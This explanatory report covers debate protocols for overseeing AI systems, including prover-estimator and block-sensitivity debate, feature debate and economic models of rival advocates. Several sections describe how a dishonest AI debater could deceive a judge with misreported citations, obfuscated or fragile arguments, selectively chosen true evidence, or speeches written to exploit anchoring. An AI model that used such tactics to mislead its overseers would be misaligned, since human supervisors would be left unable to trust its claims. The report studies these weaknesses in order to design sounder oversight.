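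The difference between these payoffs can be tiny. With ρ equal to 4 and three levels, an Alice who is always right can secure 1/256, or about 0.0039. If she is right 90% of the time, she can get at most about 0.0035 plus η, so the theorem favours always being right only if η is below about 0.0004. Bob can reduce η with more computation, but the amount he needs grows with 1/η² and with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. For ten sub-claims, the second factor alone is about a billion, so the theorem is useful only when each split has few sub-claims.

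#### What a Stackelberg equilibrium guarantees

The payoffs lead to a result about Stackelberg equilibria. In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) sees it before choosing a reply. The leader looks for the strategy that does best against the follower's best reply. In rock-paper-scissors, a leader who commits to a single move always loses, so the leader does best by committing to choose at random, which breaks even on average.

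Alice is the leader in prover-estimator debate. Bob doesn't need vastly more computation than Alice to hold her payoff down when she is dishonest, but a Bob trained against one set of lies may do badly when she changes them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that Alice always trains against a nearly optimal reply.

The proof shows that a reasonably small Bob exists, but it does not give a practical way to find him. It constructs him through repeated corrections, and each correction requires the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain, so training would have to find such a Bob instead.

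The result also holds only on average over questions. In equilibrium, Alice answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly, but the judge is not guaranteed to reward the true side in any particular debate. If the method failed because the debaters had no suitable arguments, the developer would at least have a warning, because Alice's average payoff would fall below a threshold that the developer can calculate in advance.

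#### Why fragile arguments lose

Bob can also use his reply to the ten sub-claims against a true claim. Even if all ten are true, he can maintain that exactly one is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. Alice can then show only that his estimate for one of them was 10 percentage points too low. Barnes and Christiano had noticed the same difficulty for judges. A judge can rarely tell an obfuscated argument from an honest one, because nearly every step in it is correct when checked.

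Prover-estimator debate rejects both arguments, which protects the judge from the false one but loses the true one. Alice is guaranteed to win with a true claim only if her argument is stable, meaning that if Bob's probability for every sub-claim is wrong by at most ε, the probability of the conclusion can be wrong by at most ρ times ε. An argument that needs all ten sub-claims to be true has a ρ of 10. Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so using a fragile argument doesn't help Alice win with a false claim.

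The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error because the definition of stability used conditional probabilities (the probability of one sub-claim given the others). Chen, Li and Xun, who joined as authors for the July 2026 revision, found the error and corrected the definition to use the overall probability of each sub-claim.

### Block-sensitivity debate

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen have since replaced Bob's probabilities with random checks. In Li and colleagues' October 2026 protocol, Bob can either object that Alice's argument is too fragile or choose one of her sub-claims to examine.

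In their example, Alice, an AI agent doing social science research, claims that a statistical assumption is justified. She and Bob, the other debater, agree that it is justified if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of the papers do. If her claim is false and there is no such majority, she must have misreported at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those she cites. Bob therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her by checking one cited paper at random. Sixteen independent checks would catch her about 99% of the time, regardless of how many papers there are.

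Now suppose Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption. If only one of these citations is false, there is no majority, and a random check has a 1 in 50 chance of finding the false one. To be certain, Bob has to check all 50.

The same calculation gives the values in between. If Alice cites m of 99 papers and there is no majority, at least m − 49 of her citations are false.

| Papers Alice cites, out of 99 | Fewest false citations if there is no majority | Chance that one check finds one | Fractional block sensitivity (ρ) | ρ³ |
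|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 | 125,000 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 | 770 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 | 162 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 | 59 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 | 17 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 | 8 |

#### Fractional block sensitivity

In this example, fractional block sensitivity is one divided by the chance that a single check finds a false citation. The general definition also covers arguments in which some sub-claims matter more than others. Call a set of sub-claims critical if changing Alice's answers to all of them would overturn her conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ, which cannot be negative, so that the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

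ρ = the minimum of t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q, such that the weights in every critical set sum to at least 1.

When Alice cites 66 papers, every critical set contains at least 17 of them. Bob can therefore give each paper a weight of 1/17, for a total weight ρ of 66/17, or about 3.9. He then picks each sub-claim with a probability equal to its share of ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she answered wrongly form a critical set, because correcting them all would overturn the conclusion. That set has a weight of at least 1, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

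A high ρ means that a few errors can overturn the conclusion. If the conclusion requires all n sub-claims to be true, ρ is n. If any one of n sub-claims would be enough and Alice asserts them all, ρ is 1, because the conclusion can be false only if every sub-claim is false. The stability condition in prover-estimator debate is exactly an upper limit on ρ.

#### The full debate and its cost

The rules set a limit on the fractional block sensitivity, ρ, in advance. At each level, Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and answers them, and her answers must imply the claim. Bob calculates ρ, and Alice loses immediately if it exceeds the limit. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using his weights, and Alice has to defend it by splitting it again. After d levels, a human judge decides whether her last answer is right.

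If Alice's original answer is wrong, the chance that the debate follows an error at each level is at least 1/ρ, so over d levels she loses a single debate with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64, and repeating the debate about 190 times would give a 95% chance of catching her at least once. If each split has 99 parts, checking everything would mean examining almost a million sub-claims at the bottom level. In general, the number of repetitions needed is of order ρ^d, with an extra logarithmic factor to make the chance of missing an error very small.

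If Alice's answer is right and she can answer every sub-claim in an argument within the limit, she wins every repetition. Bob's weights depend only on the argument in front of him. He doesn't have to predict how Alice will argue later or learn how she usually lies, so the same procedure works against any Alice. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy on each question, not just on average. But Alice's guarantee still requires her to find a suitable argument whose sub-claims she can answer.

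The rules also deal with the false argument about RSA-2048. Suppose Alice divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none contains a factor. One wrong range would overturn her conclusion, so ρ is 1,000. If the limit is below 1,000, Bob wins by pointing out that her argument exceeds it, without having to find a factor.

#### Why better rules cannot avoid this cost

Li and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for the case where the debaters and the judge can learn about human judgment only by asking for it, one question at a time (black-box access). The bound holds even if Bob is honest, cooperates fully with the judge, and can see the whole tree of sub-claims from the start. Suppose the tree has d levels, each sub-claim at the bottom corresponds to a different question, and ρ is the lowest fractional block sensitivity of any split. Then Bob and the judge need at least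 (1 − 2ε)ρ^d human judgments to keep their chance of error at or below ε. With three levels, a ρ of 4 and a 10% chance of error, they need at least 52 judgments. With three levels of 50-out-of-99 majorities and the same chance of error, they need at least 100,000.

The reason is similar to why Bob needed 50 checks. However Bob and the judge choose their m questions, there is some set of wrong answers that would overturn the conclusion, and their questions have at most an m/ρ^d chance of reaching any answer in that set. If they miss it, they can't tell the false claim from a true one.

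The count includes questions that Bob answers for himself by predicting what people would say, so doubly-efficient debate does not contradict the bound. In that protocol, the judge may need only one human judgment, but Bob has to go through the entire argument to decide which one to request.

To do better, a protocol would have to use some knowledge of how human judgment works. Classical proof systems with a single prover get much of their power from using the code of the procedure they are checking. Li and colleagues think it implausible that a protocol could do the same with human judgment, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgment would help.

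### Claims that are only just true

A limit on fragility can make the true side lose. Suppose the limit on ρ is 10 and 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. Alice's claim is true, and she reports the papers accurately, but her argument has a ρ of 50, so Bob objects and wins. She needs at least 55 supporting papers, so she would lose whenever 50 to 54 papers support the assumption.

Such a defeat is therefore no evidence that the claim is false. If only 49 papers supported the assumption and Alice correctly argued that there was no majority, she would have to rely on the 50 papers that did not support it, so her argument would again have a ρ of 50 and she would lose. A judge should read either result as "not established". The developers could raise the limit to 50, but three levels of such arguments would then need on the order of 125,000 debates to catch a lie reliably.

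Li and colleagues consider the limit natural for questions that depend on imprecise human judgment, because any conclusion that a single error could overturn deserves suspicion. This is reasonable for the literature review. If a judge assesses each paper correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of assessing all 50 correctly is only about 61%, so even a complete check would often give the wrong result. Alice may also be able to make her case less fragile by adding evidence. For instance, a programmer can supply several tests that support the same conclusion, so that it doesn't depend on any one of them.

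Other true claims are fragile because of what they assert. A contract is free of harmful clauses only if every clause is harmless. If Alice argues for this clause by clause and there are 200 clauses, ρ is 200. Similarly, one false step can invalidate a whole mathematical proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using software that checks formal proofs for mathematics, and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many uncertain observations. Doubly-efficient debate would suit the contract better if Alice can write out why each clause is harmless.

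It isn't known how many important questions have robust arguments, and Barnes and Christiano's physics debates give some reason for concern. When they wrote out honest arguments for two of the problems, each was less than half complete after about 30 steps, and an error in any one of many steps could have undermined the conclusion. At the final steps, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

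## When the truth rests on many small pieces of evidence

A long argument can survive errors in some of its parts. A historian may judge a letter genuine from a hundred small details of spelling, handwriting and paper, and she could be wrong about a dozen of them without having to change her mind. This is diffuse evidence, made up of many items that are weak alone and strong only together. The true side can lose if the judge stops listening before the small items have added up. Kovařík and Carey study this problem with a model they call feature debate, in which the judge can take in only a limited number of facts.

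### Feature debate

In feature debate, the world is a long list of facts. Both debaters know all of them, but the judge knows only how likely each combination is. The answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the letter is genuine.

1. Each debater names a number.
2. A random draw decides who speaks first.
3. The debaters take turns revealing one fact at a time, until each has revealed N facts. They cannot lie, and they cannot make broader claims about what the facts add up to.
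4. The naive judge updates on these facts by the rules of probability, ignoring how the debaters selected them.
5. The debater whose number is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

The error of the debate is the distance between the winning number and the truth, so it can be at most 1.

If the answer depends on no more than N facts, the truth wins under optimal play. Either debater can reveal all the relevant facts alone, and the opponent can't undo this by revealing other facts. The judge then knows the answer, so each debater's best strategy is to name it at the start.

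This guarantee no longer holds when there is even one more relevant fact than each debater can reveal. Kovařík and Carey show that the error can then be 1 in the worst case, and that it averages one half for some questions.

### Unfair, unstable and distracting questions

A question is unfair when one side has to show much more than the other. The twenty sealed boxes described earlier are an example, although the judge there still gave the truth a one in four chance. The error gets closer to 1 when each condition is unlikely in advance. Suppose somebody chose a six-digit code at random and it matches the number on a sealed ticket. The debate is about whether they match, and each debater may reveal only five facts. The true side shows five matching digits, the false side reveals facts about something else, and the judge puts the chance of a match at one in ten. If each position could hold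 any of a million symbols, the chance would be one in a million. Kovařík and Carey's proof uses facts that can take any value between 0 and 1, which brings the chance down to zero.

In an unstable debate, each new fact can reverse the verdict. Suppose ten coins lie under a cloth, all showing heads, and the debate is about whether the number of heads is odd. The judge believes that each coin has only a 1% chance of showing heads, and so gives "odd" a 9% probability. When a debater reveals one head, the judge expects the other coins to be tails and raises that probability to 92%. A second head lowers it to 7%, and a third raises it to 93%. If each debater has three turns, whoever speaks last can choose the verdict by revealing either another head or something irrelevant.

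A judge with accurate expectations would almost never see ten heads in this situation. But Kovařík and Carey warn that such failures might become normal with a biased judge. If the judge instead thinks heads and tails are equally likely, their belief stays at 50% until they see the last coin. Both debaters then do best by answering 50%, which is wrong by one half whether the true number is odd or even.

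Questions can also allow distracting evidence, which is quick to present and slow to answer. Suppose the true side needs six facts to show that a used car is in good condition, and the judge will hear twelve facts from each debater. The false side reveals that the engine number doesn't match the car's papers. To answer, the true side has to show that the engine was a replacement, that a licensed garage fitted it, and that the garage recorded the new number. Two more objections like this would bring the replies to nine facts, so the true side would need fifteen, three more than the judge will hear. The false side would have used only three of its twelve. Before the false side mentioned the engine, the judge had no particular reason to worry about it, because a mismatch was unlikely and so was the need to explain one.

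### How the strongest arguments can mislead

These complications don't arise with the letter, because its details don't interact and no objection needs several replies. Measuring belief in log-odds makes it easier to see how a limit on the number of arguments affects this case.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

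log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0. Log-odds of 1 correspond to 73%, and log-odds of −1 to 27%.

To update on a piece of evidence, the judge multiplies the odds that a claim is true by how many times as likely the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. For example, suppose the judge is deciding whether a letter is genuine, and it contains an old spelling that appears in 21% of genuine letters and 19% of forgeries. The spelling is about 1.1 times as likely in a genuine letter, so it adds ln(21/19), or about 0.1, to the log-odds that the letter is genuine. If the letter also has an odd feature of the ink that is 2.7 times as common in forgeries, that subtracts about 1.

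These values can simply be added up if the items are independent, meaning that once one knows whether the letter is genuine, one detail gives no further information about another. Each debater then has a pile of items that help their side. The order of the items doesn't affect the sum, and nothing the opponent reveals changes what an item is worth. Each debater should therefore use the N strongest items in their pile:

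judge's final log-odds = prior + N strongest items for the claim − N strongest items against it

The correct log-odds would include every item, so the judge's log-odds are off by the total strength of the unheard items for the claim minus the total strength of the unheard items against it.

Now suppose the letter is genuine. The true side has 100 items worth 0.1 each, the false side has 4 items worth 1 each, and the judge starts at 50%. All the evidence together gives log-odds of 10 − 4 = 6, or a probability of about 99.8% that the letter is genuine. Once the false side has used its four items, it fills its remaining turns with irrelevant facts. The table shows the judge's belief after debates of different lengths.

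| Arguments from each side | Total for "genuine" | Total against | Final log-odds | Judge's probability that the letter is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.9 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | −3.6 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 40 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 62 | 6.2 | 4 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 100 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 99.8% |

With four arguments each, the judge is nearly certain that a genuine letter is a forgery, although every statement in the debate was true. Each extra round up to that point makes the judge less accurate. The true side catches up only at 40 arguments each, so any shorter debate leaves the judge less accurate than no debate would. The incentive is just as bad if the debaters can choose their answers freely. With four arguments each, both should answer 2.7%, because the judge will end up at that figure whatever the truth is. Having an opponent doesn't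 prevent this, since neither debater gains by defending the correct figure.

A limit on the number of arguments favours whichever side has its evidence concentrated in a few strong items, and this can also be the true side. If four items worth 1 each supported "genuine" and twenty items worth 0.1 each counted against it, a judge who saw all the evidence would give "genuine" a probability of 88%. A judge who heard four arguments from each side would give it 97%, which is the right conclusion but with too much confidence.

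The case also depends on the details being independent. A forger who copied from a genuine letter would reproduce many of its spellings at once, so the hundred details together would be worth much less than 10. Kovařík and Carey think independence is often a reasonable approximation when people weigh pros and cons, for instance when choosing a car, and an especially good one for questionnaire answers from separate respondents. They leave open how many real debates fit the assumption.

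### When later details matter less

The hundredth detail of the letter counts as much as the first, but a short debate does much better if each fact matters less than the one before. Suppose the first fact can change the answer by at most half of its full range, the second by a quarter, the third by an eighth, and so on. After one debater has revealed the first ten facts, all the others together can change the answer by less than a thousandth of the range. The opponent cannot prevent this, so the result is nearly right even if the answer depends on infinitely many facts.

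Kovařík and Carey prove a result of this kind for a judge who takes in even less at a time. Each argument gives only one binary digit of one fact, which halves the range of values that the fact could have. A debater can reveal the most important digits first, starting with two digits of the first fact and then one of the second. If L is the most that the answer could vary in total, the error after 1 + 2 + … + n arguments from this debater is at most:

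L × (n + 2) / 2^(n+1)

This is 19% of L after 10 arguments and 0.6% after 55. The theorem gives a simpler limit, L divided by 2 to the power of √N (rounded down), but this is too low for very short debates. For one argument it gives half of L, while the calculation in the proof gives three quarters. Either way, knowing how much each argument can matter puts a limit on the error.

A project's budget might fit this description if the debaters have to start with the largest costs and the judge knows in advance that the remaining items are small. A dispute about whether a contract is safe to sign might not fit, because the last clause could matter more than all the others.

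### Summary claims

In the debates of the PSPACE theorem, debaters could make claims about large groups of facts and challenge each other's claims. Feature debate does not allow this, so the judge learns only from the facts revealed. If debaters could make such claims, the six-digit code would be easy. The true side would say that all six digits match, and the false side would have to name one that doesn't. The ten coins would also be easy, because the debaters could state how many heads there are in each half and narrow their disagreement down to one coin, as they did with the prime numbers. Kovařík and Carey think that high-level claims, and commitments that debaters cannot later abandon, are critical to the success of debate.

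Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, give a small example in which a listener has to choose between two outcomes. Each of five facts supports one outcome, and the right outcome is the one that at least three facts support. The listener has time to hear only two facts. If one speaker could win by presenting any two facts in their favour, the listener would be wrong in 10 of the 32 possible cases, those in which exactly two facts support that speaker. Glazer and Rubinstein then consider a debate in which one side claims, without proof, that three particular facts support it, and the other side wins only by showing that one of the three does not. The listener then makes no mistakes and has to check at most one fact.

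The same approach works for the letter. The true side claims that a hundred details support authenticity, and the opponent may have any of them checked. For the four objections to balance the remaining details, at least 60 of the 100 would have to be worthless, and a single random check would then have at least a 60% chance of finding one. Diffuse evidence suits feature debate poorly, but it suits random checking very well because a few mistakes cannot overturn the conclusion.

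Agreeing on what each detail is worth is harder. If every detail were worth 0.03 instead of 0.1, the hundred would add up to 3, and the letter would probably be a forgery. A spelling is worth 0.1 if it appears in 21% of genuine letters and 19% of forgeries, and 0.03 if it appears in 20.3% and 19.7%. A judge can confirm that the spelling is there by looking at the letter, but would need data on a large number of letters to tell these two cases apart. Either debater, right or wrong, could therefore exaggerate every item slightly and pass all the spot checks.

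### Longer debates

The table suggests that listening for longer would help the judge, but the judge would have to hear 62 arguments from each side to become 90% confident that the letter is genuine. Debate is supposed to help people who don't have time to hear that many arguments.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) faced this trade-off in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, where they ran debates between people about short stories that the judge had not read. In each round, the two debaters together could quote at most 1.8% of an average story, so revealing all of it would have taken about 55 rounds. An unlimited debate could have given the judge the whole text, so the researchers subtracted 0.05 from the judge's score each time the judge continued the debate. The score before these deductions was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the correct answer.

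For a judge at 50%, one item worth 0.1 moves the probability to 52.5%. On average this improves the score by only about 0.002, much less than the penalty for a round. So a judge who considers one round at a time would stop, even if a hundred such items were available. Putting several items into one speech helps, but every speech has a length limit.

Judges may stop too early for other reasons. In a third of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had ended the session after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so the debaters had no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning. However, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that additional rounds did not help in debate, though they did in consultancy, where a single adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge questions it.

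### Asking what the debaters left out

A judge can also learn from what the debaters leave out. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to imagine a dispute over which of two television channels is better, with one expert report for each weekday. The opponent has cited Tuesday's report, which favours channel A. The student has reports for Wednesday and Thursday that both favour channel B, but has time to cite only one. About 69% of the 58 students thought Wednesday was the better reply, although the two reports are equally informative. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that this need not be a fallacy, because if a debater skips Wednesday and cites Thursday, listeners take it as an admission that Wednesday's report favours the other channel.

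They show that a listener can gain a lot from rules of this kind. In the example with five facts, suppose the listener accepts two facts from one speaker only if both come from the group {1, 2, 3} or both from the group {4, 5}. Anyone with three favourable facts can find such a pair. A speaker with exactly two favourable facts can do so in only 4 of the 10 possible cases, so the number of mistakes falls from 10 to 4. If the second fact comes from the opponent instead, and the rules specify which replies count against which arguments, the number of mistakes falls to 3. No debate limited to two such arguments can do better, so the remaining mistakes are due to the limit.

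In the dispute over the letter, a judge who allowed for selection would notice when the false side ran out of items. Suppose the judge knows that 104 details are relevant and that both debaters present their strongest items first. In the fifth round, the false side produces something irrelevant. The judge can infer that the other 95 relevant details all favour authenticity and that none is worth more than 0.1. The correct probability could be anywhere between 3% and 99.8%. This range doesn't settle the question, but it is much better than accepting the 3%. The judge could not have inferred this after four rounds, because the false side might still have had strong items left.

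Kovařík and Carey use similar reasoning to end debates early. If the debate has ten rounds, the judge can see after the fourth that the true side can add at most 0.6 in the remaining six, which is not enough to change the result. Stopping there saves time without changing the verdict, but in this case the verdict is wrong. They also suggest holding a separate debate about whether a debater has argued fairly, but acknowledge that this could be even harder to judge than the original question.

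### Whether speaking last changes the outcome

A debater who speaks last can make a point without facing a reply. Kovařík and Carey conclude that if reversing the order of speakers significantly changes the result, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

For example, suppose the judge ends at 80% when the debater arguing for a high number speaks last, and at 30% when the debater arguing for a low number does. The true answer must be at least 25 percentage points away from one of these figures. If the order is random, the debaters have no reason to prefer one answer between 30% and 80% over another, so the winning answer could be wrong by 25 points or more even if both debaters play optimally. The ten coins are the extreme case, because the last speaker always wins.

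A debate can still be very misleading when the speaking order makes no difference. In the dispute over the letter, both debaters use the same items whoever speaks first, and with four arguments each the judge is 97 points from the truth. The six-digit code also gives the same result in either order. A judge who tested debates by swapping the order would detect the unstable ones but miss these failures.

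Speaking order may also affect real judges for reasons the model leaves out. Kovařík and Carey mention that the first speaker might benefit from anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to what we hear first. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports an experiment in which people judged AI-written debates about detective stories, some with one side's speeches rewritten to exploit anchoring. The rewriting moved judgments towards that side by an estimated 9.2 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.4 to 20.4, so this may have been chance. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of speaking order, because the same side always spoke first within each of the four stories.

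Discussions between language models can favour the first speaker even without a judge. *When Order Matters* (2026) describes discussions in which one stronger and two weaker models speak in turn and the majority answer counts. When the stronger model spoke first rather than last, it had more influence and the final answers were more accurate. An advantage for the first speaker is still a reason to distrust a verdict, but its cause differs from that in feature debate, where the last speaker benefits because nobody can reply. To find out which advantage is present, an experimenter would have to run the same question in both orders and see whether the first or the last speaker wins more often.

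## What economic models say about rivals who present only true evidence

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied advocates who cannot lie, mainly to find out when buyers can rely on sellers and when courts can rely on litigants. In their models, as in feature debate, an advocate may withhold evidence but cannot fake it. These models give a second reason to expect the truth to win, one that does not depend on anyone catching a false statement.

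### What a sceptical judge can learn from a single advocate

Suppose a seller has a battery that lasts 2, 5 or 11 hours, and the buyer considers these equally likely. The seller has a genuine test certificate and can either show it or say nothing. The more hours the buyer expects, the more they will pay.

If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would expect 6 hours, the average of the three. A seller with an 11-hour battery would then do better by showing the certificate. Once those sellers do so, the buyer expects 3.5 hours from a silent seller, the average of 2 and 5, so a seller with a 5-hour battery also gains by showing the certificate. Only sellers with a 2-hour battery are left, so the buyer can infer a silent seller's battery life exactly. Economists call this process unravelling.

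It requires a sceptical judge, who assumes that whatever an advocate leaves out is bad for that advocate. A naive judge infers nothing from silence and still expects 6 hours.

| Actual battery life | Sceptical buyer | Naive buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 11 hours | Seller shows the certificate, buyer expects 11 | Seller shows the certificate, buyer expects 11 |
| 5 hours | Seller shows the certificate, buyer expects 5 | Seller stays silent, buyer expects 6 |
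| 2 hours | Seller stays silent, buyer expects 2 | Seller stays silent, buyer expects 6 |

Vague but true statements don't help the seller either. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a box that could hold up to 100 apples. If the seller labels it "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven".

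Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a seller with many pieces of data, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". He had to exclude another equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores everything the seller reports and the seller reports nothing useful. Milgrom thought it unreasonable that a buyer would ignore precise information, so he required the buyer to act on whatever the seller reports.

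Under these assumptions, debate has no advantage over consultancy, because a sceptical judge learns everything from one adviser. But the judge needs to know what evidence the adviser has. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which real buyers usually can't.

Suppose only 40% of sellers have had their battery tested, and the buyer cannot tell which. A silent seller might now have no certificate to show. If only sellers with certificates for 11 hours show them, the silent sellers' batteries last about 5.2 hours on average. A seller with a certificate for 5 hours therefore hides it, and unravelling stops after one step. Shin studied an arbitrator in this position, who does not know how much the two parties know, in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (1994), and concluded that the unravelling argument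 then has no force.

Grossman also assumed that evidence is easy to communicate, but a doctor who wanted to explain their ulcer research to a patient might first have to teach the patient four years of medicine. The doctor could claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but the patient couldn't check that. For some products, a warranty can replace the missing evidence. A buyer who can't judge how well a car is built can still see whether it breaks down, so the buyer has reason to suspect a seller who won't guarantee it against breakdown.

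### How a rival can replace the judge's scepticism

A rival can make up for a judge's naivety. Suppose a second firm has the same test results and wants the buyer to expect as short a battery life as possible. The naive buyer starts out expecting 6 hours. If the battery lasts 11 hours, the seller shows the certificate. If it lasts 2 or 5 hours, the second firm shows it. The buyer learns the truth every time without having to think about either firm's motives.

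This also works with more evidence, as long as both advocates have all of it and there is room to show it, because either advocate can then show the judge everything. The same is true for short questions in feature debate.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a sophisticated and well-informed judge may not need competition, and that competition is not generally enough for a judge who is neither. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or remove the need for the judge to be sophisticated.

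Opposed interests are therefore essential, and competitors don't always have them. Two battery makers who buy the same defective cell compete for customers, but neither wants to publish the test results. As Gentzkow and Kamenica describe it, Milgrom and Roberts's model requires that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants the judge to know it. Debate is designed to meet this condition by making one debater's gain the other's loss.

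Someone who wants the judge to know the truth must also have the evidence. If the second firm has the test results only half the time, the naive buyer will overestimate half of the 2-hour and 5-hour batteries. The seller still proves that every 11-hour battery lasts 11 hours, so all the errors favour the seller.

If advocates can easily forge evidence, the buyer may see one certificate for 2 hours and another for 11. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision maker can always make the right choice when the advocates are well informed and would lose too much by misreporting, but that people can often misreport without losing much. The argument from disclosure doesn't help the buyer work out which certificate is genuine.

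Presenting evidence must also cost little compared with what it achieves. Suppose showing a certificate costs as much as two hours of battery life are worth. If the battery lasts 5 hours and the naive buyer expects 6, the second firm won't spend that much to lower the estimate by one hour. The buyer's mistake is small here because one certificate is enough to correct it. An advocate with a hundred weak pieces of evidence has to pay a hundred times, while an opponent with four strong ones pays only four times. Emons and Fluet (2016) found that when communication is costly, opposed parties typically never reveal everything, and that a judge can sometimes get a better outcome by barring one of them from reporting.

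Finally, the models assume that the judge weighs each piece of evidence correctly, though the judge may be naive about why an advocate presented it. Under the models' assumptions, the judge reaches the same verdict as they would after seeing all the evidence. That verdict can still be wrong if the evidence as a whole is misleading.

### When advocates have to pay for their evidence

An advocate often has to look for evidence before deciding whether to show it. *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a civil trial in which both sides pay to produce statistical evidence and the jury sees only a selected part of it. Although the jury is naive and starts with a bias, it reaches the decision it would make with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

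In a simple example, a jury has to estimate how often a coin lands heads, and the true figure is 70%. The jury will give the plaintiff its estimated percentage of $10,000 and the defendant the rest. Each side tosses the coin in private, paying $21 a toss, and shows the jury only the results that help its case.

Because the facts favour the plaintiff, each head costs the plaintiff $30 on average, while each tail costs the defendant $70. If both toss the coin 100 times, the plaintiff will typically show 70 heads and the defendant 30 tails. The jury treats these as if they were the results of 100 random tosses and correctly estimates that the coin lands heads 70% of the time. Neither side wants to continue, because another head would gain the plaintiff only about the $30 it costs, and another tail would gain the defendant only about the $70 it costs.

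If the jury is biased, as if it had already seen 20 tails, the defendant needs to produce only 10 more, and the jury again counts 70 heads and 30 tails. If the bias is worth 50 tails, the defendant does best by producing nothing. The plaintiff then stops at about 79 heads, because more would cost too much, and the jury estimates 61%. The bias affects the result in this case because only one side produces evidence.

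Froeb and Kobayashi suggest that critics may overstate the harm done by juries that are biased or use simple rules. In the coin example, however, the two sides spend a total of $4,200 to divide $10,000.

The result also depends on roughly equal effort. If the defendant tosses the coin 300 times and the plaintiff can afford only 100, the jury sees 90 tails and 70 heads and estimates 44%. In general, for an unbiased jury:

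odds of heads in the jury's estimate = true odds of heads × (plaintiff's tosses / defendant's tosses)

A difference in skill has the same effect. If the defendant's investigators can make three tosses for the price of one, the defendant gets 300 tosses for the same money. If the true figure is 70%, the defendant has to toss the coin more than 2.3 times as often as the plaintiff to bring the estimate below one half, but if it is 52%, about 9% more tosses are enough. So in this example the true side has a large advantage only when the evidence is very one-sided, and a slightly stronger opponent can win the close cases.

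A sceptical jury could avoid the problem by asking how many times each side tossed the coin. One side's complete records would then be enough. A naive jury doesn't ask, so it relies on both sides selecting their evidence to a similar degree.

Even with equal effort, selected evidence isn't always as informative as an ordinary sample. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a judge who uses the most favourable piece of evidence from each side with a neutral investigator who averages a sample. Neither method is always better. Suppose each side obtains many valuations of a house and presents the most favourable one. If the valuations are spread evenly between fixed limits, the midpoint of the two presented can be very accurate. If a few valuations are wildly wrong, the judge will see those, and the midpoint can be far off.

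### When the judge hears one argument from each side

When a judge has time for only part of the evidence, scepticism no longer leads to full disclosure. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only k of a seller's N results. In equilibrium, the seller shows the best k, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one shown. The buyer correctly allows for this selection, but can't distinguish between two sellers whose best k results are the same, even if their other results are very different.

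The rules of a debate can recover some of this lost information. In the dispute over two television channels, suppose that the better channel is the one favoured by most of the five weekday reports. Channel A's advocate cites a report that favours A, and channel B's advocate replies with one that favours B. In two of the 32 possible cases, all five reports favour the same channel, so one advocate has nothing to cite and the decision is easy. In the other 30, a naive judge sees one report for each channel and can only guess, and will be wrong in 15 of them on average.

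Applied to this dispute, the best rules that Glazer and Rubinstein found leave three mistakes. The judge announces in advance that B can win only with certain replies:

| Report that A cites | Replies with which B wins |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

If the reports for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday favour A, A cites Monday's. B would have to reply with Tuesday's, which also favours A, so A rightly wins. If only Monday's and Wednesday's favour A, B can answer whichever one A cites, so B rightly wins.

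B wins wrongly when Monday, Wednesday and Friday favour A, because whichever of those days A cites, B can answer with Tuesday or Thursday. A wins wrongly when only Monday and Tuesday, or only Wednesday and Thursday, favour A. In the first case, A can cite Monday, and B can't answer with Tuesday because it also favours A.

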